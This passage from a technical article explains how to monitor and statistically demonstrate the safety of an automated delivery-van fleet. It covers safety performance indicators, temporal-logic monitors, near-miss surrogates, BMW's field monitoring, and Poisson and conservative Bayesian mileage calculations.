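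When a trigger fires, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect engineers to find every part of the case that it affects and then either rebut the challenge or act on it. A rebuttal might show that another sensor compensates for the detector's misses, or that the trigger was badly set. If there is no good rebuttal, the engineers can lower the vehicles' speed, keep them out of certain places or take the fleet off the road. This is looser than Koopman and Kane's rule that a breach makes the claim false, but the two are compatible if the company states its claims precisely. If the camera misses 1.6% of mapped signs in a month, the claim "the camera misses no more than 1.5% of mapped signs" is false, but the claim that the van, with its map, misses few enough signs may still be true.

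A harder problem is that a van cannot count the pedestrians it fails to detect. The map shows where stop signs are, so the company can count the ones the van missed, but it does not show pedestrians. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, point out that engineers cannot directly measure the probability of a missed pedestrian during operation, and suggest proxies such as estimates of the model's uncertainty, or the weather, speed and time of day, which all affect perception. The company could also pay people to label a random sample of video, and it could count pedestrians whom the van detected only at close range despite a clear view.

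Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use a simulator, which has the position of every object, so they can tell what the detector missed. Their detector looks for traffic cones at roadworks. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance, and the monitor reports on ten frames at a time. To calculate belief, disbelief and uncertainty, it divides the number of good frames, the number of violations and the constant 2 by the total number of frames plus 2. Eight good frames and two violations therefore give a belief of 8/12, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12. Confidence in the claim drops immediately after a violation and recovers slowly over subsequent good frames.

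That asymmetry is deliberate and seems sensible for safety, but it means the resulting number is not an ordinary probability. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, although a badly placed row of cones could spoil several consecutive groups. The van company made the same mistake when it treated the frames of a leaf-covered stop sign as independent.

Every monitor's alerts need a timely response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for assuring robots and other physical AI systems, recommends specifying a response deadline and who is responsible for fixing the problem, along with the assumption, the signal and the threshold. A van in fog has to react within a minute, without waiting for a person, but a missing stop sign can be reported to the mapping team, as long as someone there reads the alerts.

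### Checking that the indicators work

A set of SPIs is itself a safety measure that might fail. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, therefore write an argument for it, in the same form as the rest of the safety case. Their top claim is that the SPIs keep the case valid throughout the system's life, and three lower claims support it:

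- The SPIs cover the case well enough. There are lagging SPIs for every kind of loss and near miss, leading SPIs that give enough warning, and SPIs on all the important branches of the argument.
- The company collects breaches reliably and analyses them promptly, including their root causes.
- The company responds adequately, by changing the safety case and its SPIs, restricting operation, or updating the system.

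Ratiu and colleagues then challenge their own argument in 11 places. For instance, a safety case may be too large to cover, or a leading SPI may warn too late for anyone to act. They propose eight further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to show when such problems occur. One detects losses that occurred without any breach lower in the case. Another detects a second breach of an SPI before the team has finished analysing the first, which suggests the team is overloaded. Others detect breaches that have no identifiable cause or that recur after a fix.

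Suppose a van injures a cyclist in a month when the other three SPIs are all within their thresholds. The first meta-SPI would reveal a gap in the company's table, which has two SPIs about stop signs and none about cyclists, but it would do so only after the injury. A related meta-SPI compares higher and lower levels of the case, so it could reveal the same gap earlier if the company had an SPI for near misses with cyclists. The pattern is a good checklist for now, but Ratiu and colleagues describe it as initial work and have yet to validate the meta-SPIs.

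### Checking a rule over time

Some claims concern timing, which a count cannot express. Suppose the company claims that if the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below a distance d, braking begins within two seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules of this kind. It combines comparisons, such as "gap < d", with operators such as "always" and "at some point in the next two seconds". If d is 20 metres and braking means slowing by at least 2 metres per second squared, the rule becomes:

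always (gap < 20 → at some point within 0–2 s, deceleration ≥ 2)

A program can check a recorded signal against this formula and return true or false. It can also calculate a robustness value, which is positive if the signal satisfies the formula, negative if the signal violates it, and further from zero the larger the margin.

The program first turns each comparison into a margin. Metres and metres per second squared are not comparable, so here it divides each margin by its threshold, giving (gap − 20)/20 for the gap and (deceleration − 2)/2 for braking. For "at some point within two seconds", it takes the largest braking margin in that period. For the "if", it takes the larger of the gap margin and that braking margin, because either a wide gap or prompt braking satisfies the rule. For "always", it takes the smallest result over the whole series.

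In this example, a car pulls in ahead of the van just before the two-second mark.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Gap margin | Largest braking margin within 2 s | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 0 | 0.70 | −1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 33 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16 | 1 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
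| 5 | 17 | 4 | – | – | – |
| 6 | 21 | 2 | – | – | – |

The last two rows have no result because the record does not cover the two seconds after them. The smallest result is 0.50, so the van obeyed the rule. If it had braked one second later, the largest braking margin at the two-second mark would have been −0.50 and the larger of the two margins would have been −0.10, so the van would have broken the rule.

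The value of −0.10 is small only because the gap was 10% below the limit. The calculation measures how far the signals were from their thresholds, not how late the van braked, so a small value can accompany a long delay. The company should also sample more than once a second, because braking after 1.1 seconds and braking after 2 seconds look the same in this record.

A fixed gap of 20 metres is also crude, because a fast van needs more room than a slow one. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) monitors an adaptive cruise control system with a curve that relates speed to safe distance. It uses a different formalism, a model that enters a failure state as soon as the vehicle breaks the rule. The monitor can also issue commands to prevent a violation instead of finding it in the record afterwards.

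### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Rules and counts cover dangers that somebody thought of. To find others, engineers can look for sensor data unlike the data they used to train and test the system. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy suggest measuring simple properties of each image, such as its light level and colours. Engineers can also compare the network's internal values with those that the training images produced, or run several separately trained networks and see whether their outputs differ.

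Each technique gives a score, and the company decides how high the score must be before the software treats an input as unfamiliar. A higher threshold misses more unfamiliar inputs but raises fewer false alarms about ordinary streets. Suppose that one frame in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and that the software flags 90% of unfamiliar frames and 1% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 frames, it finds 90 of the 100 unfamiliar frames and raises 999 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. At ten frames a second, a van would get a false alarm about every ten seconds.

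*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores its perception monitor on both how much safety it adds and how much it reduces availability. Availability matters because a van that stopped at every alarm could not make its deliveries. The van company can set different thresholds for different purposes. It could save video for review at a low score and stop the van only when a high score lasts for a second or more, although this stopping rule would miss a strange object that appears only briefly.

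Whether an input is unfamiliar is an imperfect guide to whether it is dangerous. The detector may handle an oddly painted lorry well, while a stop sign behind leaves looks much like any other hedge. A rising share of frames flagged as unfamiliar is therefore good evidence against the claim that the assumptions still hold, but a low share is little evidence of how many signs or people the vans miss.

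### Near misses as substitutes for crashes

Injury crashes are so rare that the company would also like to learn from near misses. A common measure is time-to-collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. If a van travelling at 12 metres per second is 14 metres behind a cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second, the gap closes at 7 metres per second and the time-to-collision is two seconds. Liu, Prato and Markkula calculate it at junctions, where paths cross, by dividing the distance between two vehicles' outlines, measured along the direction of their relative motion, by their relative speed (*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, 2026).

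Near misses tend to occur where crashes occur. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) compared hard braking, detected through Google's Android Auto, with ten years of police-reported crashes on more than 160,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking per mile had more crashes per mile, even after allowing for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. But the relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, a doubling of hard braking went with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1% more in California. The van company could use such data to decide which streets to examine first, but not to convert its own hard-braking count into a crash rate.

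Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare and extreme values, offers a way to make that conversion without any crashes. For each near miss, the analyst records the lowest time-to-collision and keeps only the cases below some threshold. A collision is a time-to-collision of zero, so the analyst fits a curve to how far the near misses fell below the threshold and extends it to zero. The usual curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, has a scale σ and a shape ξ. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, the probability that a near miss becomes a collision is:

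R = (1 + 1.5ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Suppose the vans have 400 such near misses in 100,000 miles, and the best fit is σ = 0.4 and ξ = −0.2. Then R is 0.25 to the fifth power, or about one in 1,000, and the expected number of collisions in that distance is 0.39, or 3.9 per million miles. These are collisions of every kind, so the company still has to estimate what share of them would injure someone.

The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve where there are no data. It would fall to 0.8 collisions per million miles if ξ were −0.25 and σ 0.425, which would fit the same near misses almost as well, and rise to 8.9 if ξ were −0.15 and σ 0.375. With 400 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.04, so chance alone could easily produce either value of ξ.

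Tests against real crashes are encouraging but weak. Liu and colleagues simulated traffic at five junctions in Leeds, using a model trained on recordings of human drivers, and extrapolated from the simulated near misses to yearly crashes. When they analysed each simulation run separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates. When they pooled the runs, only three did. At one junction with one real crash a year, averaging separate runs predicted 1.79 crashes and pooling them predicted 0.01. The intervals were also easy to fall within, because the junctions had so few crashes. For one crash a year, the interval ran from 0.21 to 2.92. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* also reports estimates within the intervals for observed crashes at each of its sites, but neither result concerns automated vehicles.

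*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) is more sceptical of near-miss measures in general, calling them reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk. Many encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and researchers have not agreed on which values between about 1 and 2.5 seconds indicate danger.

Knipling's more basic objection, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, is that near misses and serious crashes are often different kinds of event. Researchers usually find near misses by looking for evasive manoeuvres such as hard braking, but many people crash because they never react. Truck drivers took no avoiding action in 1.5% of 915 near misses and similar events, compared with 43.8% of truck crashes that killed or injured someone. Knipling also re-examines a 2010 report for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in which Guo and colleagues compared crashes and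 near misses from an earlier study of 100 instrumented cars. The crashes and near misses happened in very similar weather, but 54% of the crashes involved a single vehicle, compared with 8% of the near misses.

Guo and colleagues accepted that crashes and near misses are different types of event but still thought near misses useful for specific purposes, and Knipling agrees with that much. More recently, the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence rated 2,000 near misses by severity in *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) and found them useful for studying moderate and severe events. It left the most extreme crashes to future research.

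Knipling's objection is especially serious for a learned system. If a van fails to detect a pedestrian, it does not brake or calculate a time-to-collision, so if the pedestrian jumps clear, the record contains nothing unusual. Extreme value theory cannot correct for this, because it assumes that collisions are the most extreme outcomes of the same process that produces the recorded near misses. The company can still use near misses to compare streets or software versions, and it can make the record of them more complete by running a slower, more accurate detector over the saved sensor data. It should not put an extrapolated crash rate in its safety case without evidence that the vans' near misses and collisions have the same causes.

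### BMW's monitoring of emergency stops

Developers can also learn from the occasions when a system in their fleet cannot keep driving. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the person in the driver's seat looks away. At Level 3, that person must take over when the system signals them to. If they don't, or if something fails, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, typically by stopping.

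These manoeuvres are a safety measure, but a car that stops on a motorway also creates a danger. In the framework's example of field monitoring, a dedicated team therefore works around the clock to analyse every such manoeuvre in the customer fleet. If the manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, preset criteria require BMW to shut the system down there immediately. Werling and colleagues give three reasons for monitoring a system that has already passed its safety assessment. The developers may have overlooked a hazard, real conditions may differ from their assumptions, and traffic may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves.

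The response is unusually concrete, since the company decides in advance what will make it stop. Werling and colleagues also write that the system is operating within expected norms, but they do not give the number of manoeuvres, the distance driven or the criteria for a shutdown, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The van company could track its own emergency stops in the same way, provided it does not treat every fall in their number as good news, since the vans would also stop less often if their monitor had stopped detecting fog.

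### Common faults in the record

The most basic fault is to count events without recording exposure. Suppose the vans brake hard 40 times in one month and 30 times in the next, when half the fleet is in the workshop for part of the month. If the vans drove 111,000 miles in the first month and 74,000 in the second, the rate rose from 3.6 to 4.1 per 10,000 miles even though the count fell. The mileage should also exclude driving during which events could not be recorded. For this reason, Li and colleagues divided their hard-braking counts by the distance that vehicles drove while detection was active. The company should also record exposure separately for each software version and type of weather, since that level of detail can change a reliability estimate.

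Definitions also change. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* lists several researchers' definitions of a near-crash, which give different counts from the same driving. One requires both sharp braking and a sideways acceleration, while another accepts any one of several signs, such as following a vehicle by less than 0.6 seconds. If the van company adopts a stricter definition in the same week as a software update, the count of near misses will fall and the update will appear to be the cause. The company can prevent this by keeping the original speed and distance signals and recounting the old events under the new definition. It should do the same for its internal definition of an injury crash, which may differ from the legal reporting definition.

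A third fault comes from saving data only when something happens. Full sensor data take up a lot of space, so a van might keep them only around hard braking or a collision. Suppose the sun was low in 20 of 40 saved clips of hard braking. If the sun is low during half of all driving, hard braking is equally frequent in low sun and at other times, but if it is low during only 5% of driving, hard braking is 19 times as frequent in low sun. The clips cannot show which is true, because the company did not keep the data from uneventful driving. This method also fails to record cases where the van drives past an undetected pedestrian without braking.

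Human drivers can leave a similar gap. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, imagine an automatic braking system that works badly on tight bends. If people habitually slow down there, years of data from their cars will not reveal the weakness, but it will appear when a driverless vehicle takes the bends faster. The vans' early record has this problem, because safety drivers probably took over before many of the situations that would have tested the software. The company should record every takeover and replay it in a simulator to estimate what the van would have done without the intervention. It should also save short clips at random times, to have ordinary driving to compare with the events and a chance of finding the pedestrians that the software missed.

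## Calculating what a record with few or no failures proves

Suppose the van company keeps a good record and it contains no injury crashes. Luck can produce the same record even if the vans don't average fewer than one injury crash per million miles. A fleet that averages exactly one has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without any. Before claiming a lower rate, the company has to work out how far the vans must drive without an injury crash for luck to become an unlikely explanation.

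### Three million miles without a crash

The usual calculation treats crashes as a Poisson process with a constant rate. It assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, and that a crash in one mile does not change the chance in any other. Software updates, seasonal weather and faults that recur on the same street can all break these assumptions, but the model shows how much evidence a company needs even when they hold.

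If the rate is p crashes per mile, the probability of no crashes in n miles is e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is 3.0, so a fleet needs about 3/p crash-free miles to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is below p. For the vans, p is one per million, so they need 3.0 million miles. To allow for one crash, the company adds the probability of exactly one, pn·e^(−pn), and finds the distance at which the total falls to 5%, which is 4.7 million miles.

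| Crashes allowed | Miles needed | Time at the fleet's present pace | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 2.2 years | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 3.5 years | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 4.7 years | 39% | 97% |

The crash-free test is the shortest, but many good fleets would fail it. A fleet that crashes at half the permitted rate would fail 78% of the time. A company that expects its vans to be only a little better than the limit should plan for a longer test that allows some crashes.

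### What 95% confidence means

"95% confidence" means that a fleet that averages one or more injury crashes per million miles would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean a 95% probability that vans that passed meet the claim. That probability also depends on how many bad fleets took the test.

Suppose 100 companies take a test that a fleet passes at 95% confidence if it drives 3.0 million miles without an injury crash. Twenty of the fleets average one injury crash per ten million miles, and the other 80 average exactly one per million, which is just too many. About 15 of the good fleets and 4 of the bad ones will pass. About one in five of the fleets that pass is therefore bad, although they all passed at 95% confidence.

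The company must also choose its test before starting. If it aims for 3.0 million crash-free miles, has a crash, and then switches to the 4.7-million-mile test, the chance of passing a fleet exactly at the limit rises from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against extending a test like this. They also examine sequential tests, in which the tester checks the results continuously and decides whether to go on. These tests can validly continue after a crash, but they do little to shorten the minimum distance. At 99% confidence, a sequential test can beat the crash-free test only if the tester accepts about a 92% or greater chance of failing a fleet that is good enough.

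The 95% level is a convention. ISO 21448, the standard that covers harm caused without a malfunction, does not set a confidence level, and Betschinske and colleagues note that its worked example uses 67%. At that level the vans would need only 1.1 million crash-free miles, but a fleet whose crash rate was exactly at the limit would have a one in three chance of passing.

### The RAND study and very rare failures

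The calculation became well known in 2016, when Kalra and Paddock applied it to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

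A fleet of 1,000 cars driving as much would need 15 months, so the distance is easier to cover now than it was for the test fleets of 2016. But putting 1,000 driverless cars on public roads to find out whether they are safe amounts to releasing them. Kalra and Paddock asked what test-driving could prove before release and concluded that it could prove very little about deaths. They thought a few million miles could be enough for injuries, which are much more common, and this agrees with the figure for the vans.

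Estimating a rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. By the same method, the vans would have to record 96 injury crashes, which would take about 70 years at one per million miles.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, argued that some systems have to be so reliable that no practical amount of testing could show that they are. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) describes the aviation example behind the argument. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole life of an aircraft type, and they translate this into no more than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that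 rate at 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Western aviation regulators therefore accept evidence that the developer followed demanding practices, rather than asking for a statistical demonstration that software is free of dangerous design faults. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, asks for evidence of good development and for independent checks that include statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this approach more realistic, but they point out that nuclear systems of this kind usually have other layers of protection, so no single system has to be extremely reliable.

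The vans can feasibly drive enough miles to test the injury claim, but not a claim about deaths. To show a rate below one death per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a death, which would take about 220 years at its present pace.

### Using what the company knew beforehand

By the time the vans start driving without safety drivers, the company has test results, simulations and a design that includes a monitor built from ordinary rules. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the record. It starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible crash rate before the driving begins, and uses the record to update those probabilities. The result is a direct statement about the vans, such as a 95% probability that their rate is below one per million miles.

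Nobody knows the whole prior distribution, and with no crashes the answer depends heavily on its shape. Statisticians commonly use two priors to represent having no knowledge of the crash rate. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives 3.0 million miles for the vans, the same distance as before. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero, gives 1.9 million, so choosing it over the flat prior reduces the required distance by more than a million miles.

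Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this choice. The company states only the part of the prior that it can defend, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with that part and the record. Earlier versions applied to systems that never failed in testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu et al., 2019) extended CBI to records with a few crashes, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako et al., 2020) developed it further.

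Let X be the unknown crash rate per mile. The partial prior consists of two statements:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ and Pr(X ≥ p_l) = 1

The engineering goal, ε, is a rate well below the one the company wants to prove, and θ is the company's confidence before driving that the vans have reached that goal. The floor, p_l, is the lowest rate anyone could believe, and it is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. The van company might aim for one injury crash per ten million miles, be 80% confident that the vans have achieved it, and set the floor at one per hundred million.

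Infinitely many priors fit these statements. To find the worst one, we divide the possible rates into three ranges: up to ε, from ε to p, and above p. One suitably chosen rate from each range (x₁, x₂ and x₃) can represent that range without changing the result of this calculation. Because x₂ meets the company's claim, any probability assigned to it helps the company. The worst prior therefore assigns no probability to x₂, which leaves θ at x₁ and 1 − θ at x₃.

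The worst case also puts x₁ where the record would be as surprising as possible and x₃ where it would be as unsurprising as possible, so that the record favours the bad rate as much as it can. Under the theorem, the probability that the vans meet the claim after k crashes in n miles is at least:

θL(x₁) / [θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃)], where L(x) = x^k(1 − x)^(n−k)

With no crashes, a higher rate always makes the record more surprising. The worst good rate is therefore ε, and the worst bad rate is p, or strictly a rate just above it. The guaranteed confidence becomes:

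θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For the vans, ε is one per ten million and p is one per million. After 1.73 million crash-free miles, (1 − ε)^n is 0.841 and (1 − p)^n is 0.177. With θ = 0.8, the top of the fraction is 0.673 and the bottom is 0.673 + 0.035, so the guaranteed confidence is 95%. The company therefore needs about 1.7 million miles instead of the 3.0 million required by the ordinary test. With θ = 0.5 it needs about 3.3 million, so a weak prior belief can require more miles than the ordinary test does.

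Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths, using a goal of one-hundredth of the human rate. With 90% prior confidence that it meets that goal, a fleet needs 69 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million miles. RAND's figure is 275 million.

The theorem cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however far the vans drive. The company stated only an 80% probability that the rate is at or below ε, so in the worst case all of that probability lies at ε itself. To claim fewer than one injury crash per twenty million miles, the company would have to make and defend a further statement about rates that low.

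### What one crash does to the calculation

If the vans have one injury crash, the required distance with θ = 0.8 becomes about 6.2 million miles. The observed rate at that distance is 0.16 crashes per million miles, which is between ε and p. Among the good rates, a crash is now least likely at the floor, so x₁ moves from ε down to one per hundred million miles. The bad rate stays at p.

A reader can check the figure by dividing the weight on the good rate by the weight on the bad one. This ratio has to reach 19 for 95% confidence. The prior contributes a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the crash contributes 1/100, because it is 100 times less likely at the floor than at p. The crash-free miles then have to contribute a factor of 475. Their factor is e^(0.99n), where n is the number of miles in millions, and it reaches 475 at 6.2 million miles.

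The possibility that the vans are extremely safe counts against the company. If they were that safe, a crash in six million miles would be very unlikely, so the crash makes the bad rate more plausible. The floor on the crash rate matters for the same reason. With a floor of one per billion miles, the distance rises to 8.5 million miles. With no floor, a single crash would invalidate the guarantee, because the worst case could put the whole 80% on a rate of zero.

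A company that kept using the zero-crash worst case, with x₁ at ε, would calculate that it needed only 4.3 million miles, but the true guarantee at that distance is 74%. Zhao and colleagues warn about reusing an assumption that is cautious for one question on another question where it is optimistic.

| Prior confidence θ | Miles with no crash | Miles with one crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 million | 5.4 million |
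| 0.8 | 1.7 million | 6.2 million |
| 0.5 | 3.3 million | 7.6 million |
| 0.2 | 4.8 million | 9.0 million |

Every figure in the last column is higher than the 4.7 million miles that the ordinary one-crash test requires. With this goal and floor, strong prior confidence reduces the miles required only if nobody is hurt. If the company reached 1.7 million miles and then had a crash, it would need to drive another 4.5 million miles without one, which would take more than three years.

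### Where prior confidence can come from

A company that set θ at 0.95 would not have to drive at all, because it would have assumed the confidence it wanted to prove. An assessor should therefore examine θ at least as closely as the record.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of dangerous faults. The company should reduce that fraction if it doubts the data, and can raise it after successful simulations. This approach best suits simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as the vans' monitor. But Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works without considering the particular vehicle it protects.

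Historical evidence for θ is also scarce. In the vans' case, θ concerns a rate ten times lower than the one the company wants to prove. Confirming from the road that just one earlier fleet had reached that rate would take 30 million crash-free miles from that fleet, and a figure like 80% requires several such fleets. The company also can't count the same miles twice, so if its confidence rests partly on 500,000 miles of earlier driving, it has to leave those miles out of n.

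Another source is a model of how crashes happen. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car moving between eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. When a hazard appears, the car may detect it in time, detect it late or overlook it, and an overlooked hazard may disappear or cause a crash. The researchers estimate how often cars move between states from recordings of human driving, and describe how to estimate the perception failures from data on the perception system. These events are far more common than crashes, so the model needs much less driving. But it includes only hazards that call for braking, and a self-driving car may get into different situations from the human drivers in the recordings. The model could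 help the van company justify a modest θ, provided that the company also allows for the chance that the model is wrong.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that there is no standard way to turn such knowledge into a prior, and recommend a flat prior until there is one. CBI's developers reply that a complete prior chosen for convenience also adds assumptions. Both objections are fair. For the vans, a θ of 0.8 looks difficult to defend while their safety depends heavily on learned perception, and below about 0.56 CBI requires more crash-free miles than the ordinary test. An assessor might reasonably ask to see the results for several values of θ and the evidence for each value.

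### Releasing the fleet in steps

The company wants to start deliveries before it has driven 3.0 million miles. Bishop and colleagues propose a more modest claim for this stage. The company asks how much further the vans can drive while the probability of a crash stays below an agreed level, rather than whether the long-run crash rate is low enough. They call this distance the confidence horizon. Each crash-free period extends it, so the company can then drive further or add vans, a process they call "confidence bootstrapping".

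CBI can supply the horizon, but the worst case changes because the question has changed. The bad rate is now the one that threatens the next stretch of driving most. It must be low enough for the vans to have survived so far by luck, and high enough to make a crash likely soon. With θ = 0.8 and ε at one per ten million, the van company gets these horizons for a 90% chance of no injury crash:

| Crash-free miles so far | Further miles with at least a 90% chance of no injury crash | Time with today's fleet | Time with twice as many vans |
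|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 190,000 | 51 days | 26 days |
| 500,000 | 490,000 | 132 days | 66 days |
| 1,000,000 | 640,000 | 173 days | 86 days |
| 2,000,000 | 780,000 | 211 days | 105 days |

A larger fleet reaches the horizon sooner, so the company has to control how quickly the fleet grows. Under this prior, no record can extend the horizon beyond about 1.05 million miles, because vans that just meet the engineering goal have a 10% chance of an injury crash over that distance.

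These horizons depend on the company's prior confidence. With a flat prior, a fleet that has driven any distance without a crash has only an even chance of driving the same distance again without one. After 100,000 crash-free miles, the horizon over which it had a 90% chance of avoiding a crash would be about 11,000 miles, or three days of driving.

The first driverless miles are the hardest to justify. Before the vans have driven any, the company's prior can't guarantee even an 80% chance of avoiding a crash over any distance, because the remaining 20% of the probability could be on vans that crash almost immediately. The company could begin with safety drivers, but miles driven with them only partly show how the vans would behave without them. Otherwise it has to accept a higher risk at the start.

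*SCSC Talk* (2022), a summary of a Safety-Critical Systems Club seminar lecture, argues that relying on crash-free test miles in this way exposes other road users to undue risk. The objection applies even when a developer starts out believing that the system is probably perfect. A fleet with ten injury crashes per million miles has a 63% chance of injuring someone in its first 100,000 miles, and the company would learn that the crash rate was too high only after someone was hurt. A fleet exactly at the limit of one per million has a 90% chance of completing those miles without an injury crash, so completing them is weak evidence that a fleet meets the claim.

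The lecture proposes bootstrapping on the safety case instead. The van company could add vehicles only when its safety performance indicators have stayed within their thresholds and it has dealt with every new defeater. A rise in missed stop signs would then halt the expansion before anyone was hurt. This seems a better rule than counting crash-free miles alone, but it works only if the indicators detect the dangers that matter. The company could apply both rules by also requiring that the next step lie within the horizon.

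### Ways to reduce the mileage

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving for driver-assistance and automated driving systems. They found that all ten had significant gaps or weaknesses and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The most useful method for the vans is probably to split a rare event into a more common event and the chance that it leads to harm.

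Suppose the company is worried about injuries from needless emergency stops. It counts 40 such stops in a million miles, so at 97.5% confidence the true rate is below about 54 per million miles. It also has records of 1,000 needless stops, none of which injured anyone, so at 97.5% confidence fewer than 0.37% of stops cause an injury. Multiplying the two limits gives an upper limit of about 0.2 injury crashes of this kind per million miles. The two chances of error add up to 5%, so the combined confidence is at least 95%. If the company had counted only injuries, a million miles with none would have supported a limit of 3.0 per million miles at 95% confidence.

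The saving depends on the 1,000 stops. The vans would have to drive 25 million miles to make that many, so the records must come from other vehicles, perhaps an older model. If the new vans brake harder or stop in busier places, the 0.37% does not apply to them, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established way to correct it. The company would also have to repeat the calculation for every other way a van could injure someone and add up the results.

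A second method uses redundancy. If a van does something dangerous only when two independent systems both fail, the company can test each system against a much easier target. It has already applied this reasoning to the map and the camera at stop signs. At roadworks, however, the map and camera are not independent, so multiplying their chances of failure underestimates the chance that both fail.

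Both methods count failures of parts of the system, which are more frequent than crashes, and their results depend on how detailed the record is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can fail by intervening when it should not or by failing to intervene when it should. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two errors of each kind, but a less detailed log might show only the total of four errors. They extend CBI to account for the missing detail and find that a claim based on the less detailed log can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the log conservatively.

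If a van brakes and no accident follows, recording the kind of error requires reconstructing what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulator. Salako and Muhammad's calculation assumes that the kind of error is always recorded correctly, so the company still has to allow for mistakes.

### Estimating risk from scenario tests

Developers usually prefer to test chosen scenarios in a simulator, but the share of these tests that a van fails is not its failure rate on the road. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) calculate the road failure rate by weighting the van's failure rate in each kind of scenario by how often that kind occurs in operation. If scenarios of kind i make up a share w_i of all encounters and the van fails a fraction f_i of those, its probability of failure per encounter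 is the sum of w_i × f_i over all kinds.

Suppose the van company runs 10,000 simulated tests of each of three kinds of encounter.

| Encounter | Share on the road | Failures in 10,000 tests | Estimated failures per million encounters | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 90% | 0 | 0 | 270 |
| Crossing traffic at a junction | 9.9% | 1 | 10 | 47 |
| Child running into the road | 0.1% | 20 | 2 | 3 |

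The vans failed 21 of 30,000 tests, or 700 per million, but the weighted estimate is 12 per million. Junctions contribute most of that estimate, even though the vans failed only one junction test. The largest uncertainty comes from following another vehicle, where the vans failed no tests. Vans follow other vehicles so often that a failure rate too low to show up in 10,000 tests could still cause many failures on the road. To get a better estimate of overall risk, the company should run its next tests on vehicle-following.

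Each fraction f_i also has to be representative of its kind of encounter. If the simulator is set to search for the worst junctions, the company must correct for that too.

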